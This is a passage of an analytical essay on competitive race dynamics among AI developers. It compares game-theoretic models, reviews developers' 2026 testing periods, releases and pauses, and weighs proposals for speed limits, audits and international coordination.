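If the risk is below 2% a year, the firms race, because racing raises their profits by more than the danger lowers them. Between 2% and 5%, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 5%, holding back is a stable outcome, but racing forever no longer is one.

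Self-interest can therefore restrain competitors, but only when the danger to their own profits is large. The firms in this example would still race at a risk of 1% a year, which is ten times the 1-in-1,000 limit in earlier examples.

| Model | Whose behaviour determines the risk | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Usually more risk |
| Polborn | The least restricted player's | Less risk beyond two, if nobody wants to win too badly |
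| Gan | Everybody's, added together | More total risk in the cases calculated |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The more advanced firm's | Not examined, since there are always two firms |

The models also differ on the effects of secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's, hiding new AI models inside a company makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to what others do, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can agree to hold back and start racing again if one of them cheats. Today's developers are more like the two firms because they can observe and respond to each other's releases, so openness about internal models is probably worth having.

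Experiments with human players give some support to the idea that competition itself makes people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. But such games are simple. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares AI models with human players, a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, and a company that later fails because of its unsafe moves loses only its own winnings. The possibility of a catastrophe that ruined every player might make them more careful, or might make each feel that caution was pointless unless the others were cautious too.

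### How developers have behaved

Testing periods are one way to check these models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a forthcoming model, while testers had spent six months on GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition for the shorter period. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and the length of a test is only a rough guide to how thorough it was.

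Release dates also suggest a race. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and November 18, 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and two more models on November 9. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar contrast at OpenAI, which was using AI to speed up its research while its chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down. Still, companies with similar technology and customers might release models at similar times even if they ignored one another.

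Anthropic has stated its motive most clearly. In 2023 it pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026, citing the danger of letting less careful developers set the pace. This resembles the reasoning of Polborn's stricter players, who give up restrictions that only put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as revenue, but that would also fit a race.

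The pauses later in 2026 are harder to explain this way. OpenAI paused training more than once and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer and later delayed training its next model from November to January. It also imposed a 14-day pause on using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

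In Polborn's model, no developer would be stricter than the least careful competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer could be stricter, since it may slow down when it thinks a disaster has become more likely or when it expects its rival to slow down in response. The incidents of 2026 could have changed developers' views on either point.

A sceptic would say that the pauses required little sacrifice from the companies or were useful to them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when training was originally due to start, and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them then. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft. But the same article accepts that a delay happened, because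 Anthropic had mentioned it in an October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also reports Amodei's claim that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably used up much of a several-month lead.

Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), so a six-week pause is a large part of most leads. Even so, one company's restraint may do little to reduce the total risk. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows almost to a stop, the others slow down only a little, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to all three.

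### The calls to slow down together

Developers have used much the same argument to ask for common rules. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September 2026, after Amodei's essay, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI.

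On November 30 Amodei proposed that Congress legislate on five principles. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. It is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can study them.

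OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered the same day with a different proposal, shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI may be, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios column. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before passing the next limit. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

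David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argues that a big developer can spread the fixed costs of compliance over one family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. This is a serious objection to requiring audits and evaluators for every developer. It applies less to a waiting period, which would most burden the companies that train frontier models most often.

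Another critic, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan relies on a regulator but does nothing to keep that regulator honest. A regulator that can stop any model would have dangerous power, but that is a reason for courts and legislators to supervise it, as they do other agencies. US President Donald Trump's objections matter more in practice. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists them among the main obstacles to coordination, along with profit and foreign competition.

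Others think the proposals are too weak. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

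By early December, Congress had passed none of this. The main shared arrangement was the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies had signed in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed with the government to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Gan points out that the accord doesn't restrict how fast anyone develops AI, so each company still gains as much from speeding up as before.

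### Whether any of the proposals would limit the total

A shared waiting period could reduce the effects that developers have on one another. If B knows that A must also wait, B has less to gain by cutting its own tests short. In the example with three developers, a rule that eliminated these effects would lower the total risk from 0.42% to 0.30%.

Amodei's waiting period would not keep the total at 0.30%, because it doesn't restrict the number of developers, the risk from each model or the number of people who use each model. With a 90-day wait, one developer could train at most about four generations of models a year, each with help from the last, so twelve developers could train 48. OpenAI's limit on intelligence has a similar gap, since a hundred models just below the limit could together be more dangerous than one just above it.

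The accord's audits could make each company safer, but nobody has to add up what the auditors find. The legal power to block a model comes closest to a collective limit, but only if legislators also cap the total risk and tell the regulator to count each release's effects on other developers. An American law still wouldn't cover developers in China, which is the strongest part of Lifland's case for an international agreement.

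The public also cannot rely on the companies to choose a suitable limit together. Gan's common rule would be best for the companies' profits, but it still leaves a 6% chance of a catastrophe over 69 months. That is about 1% a year, ten times the illustrative limit of 1 in 1,000.
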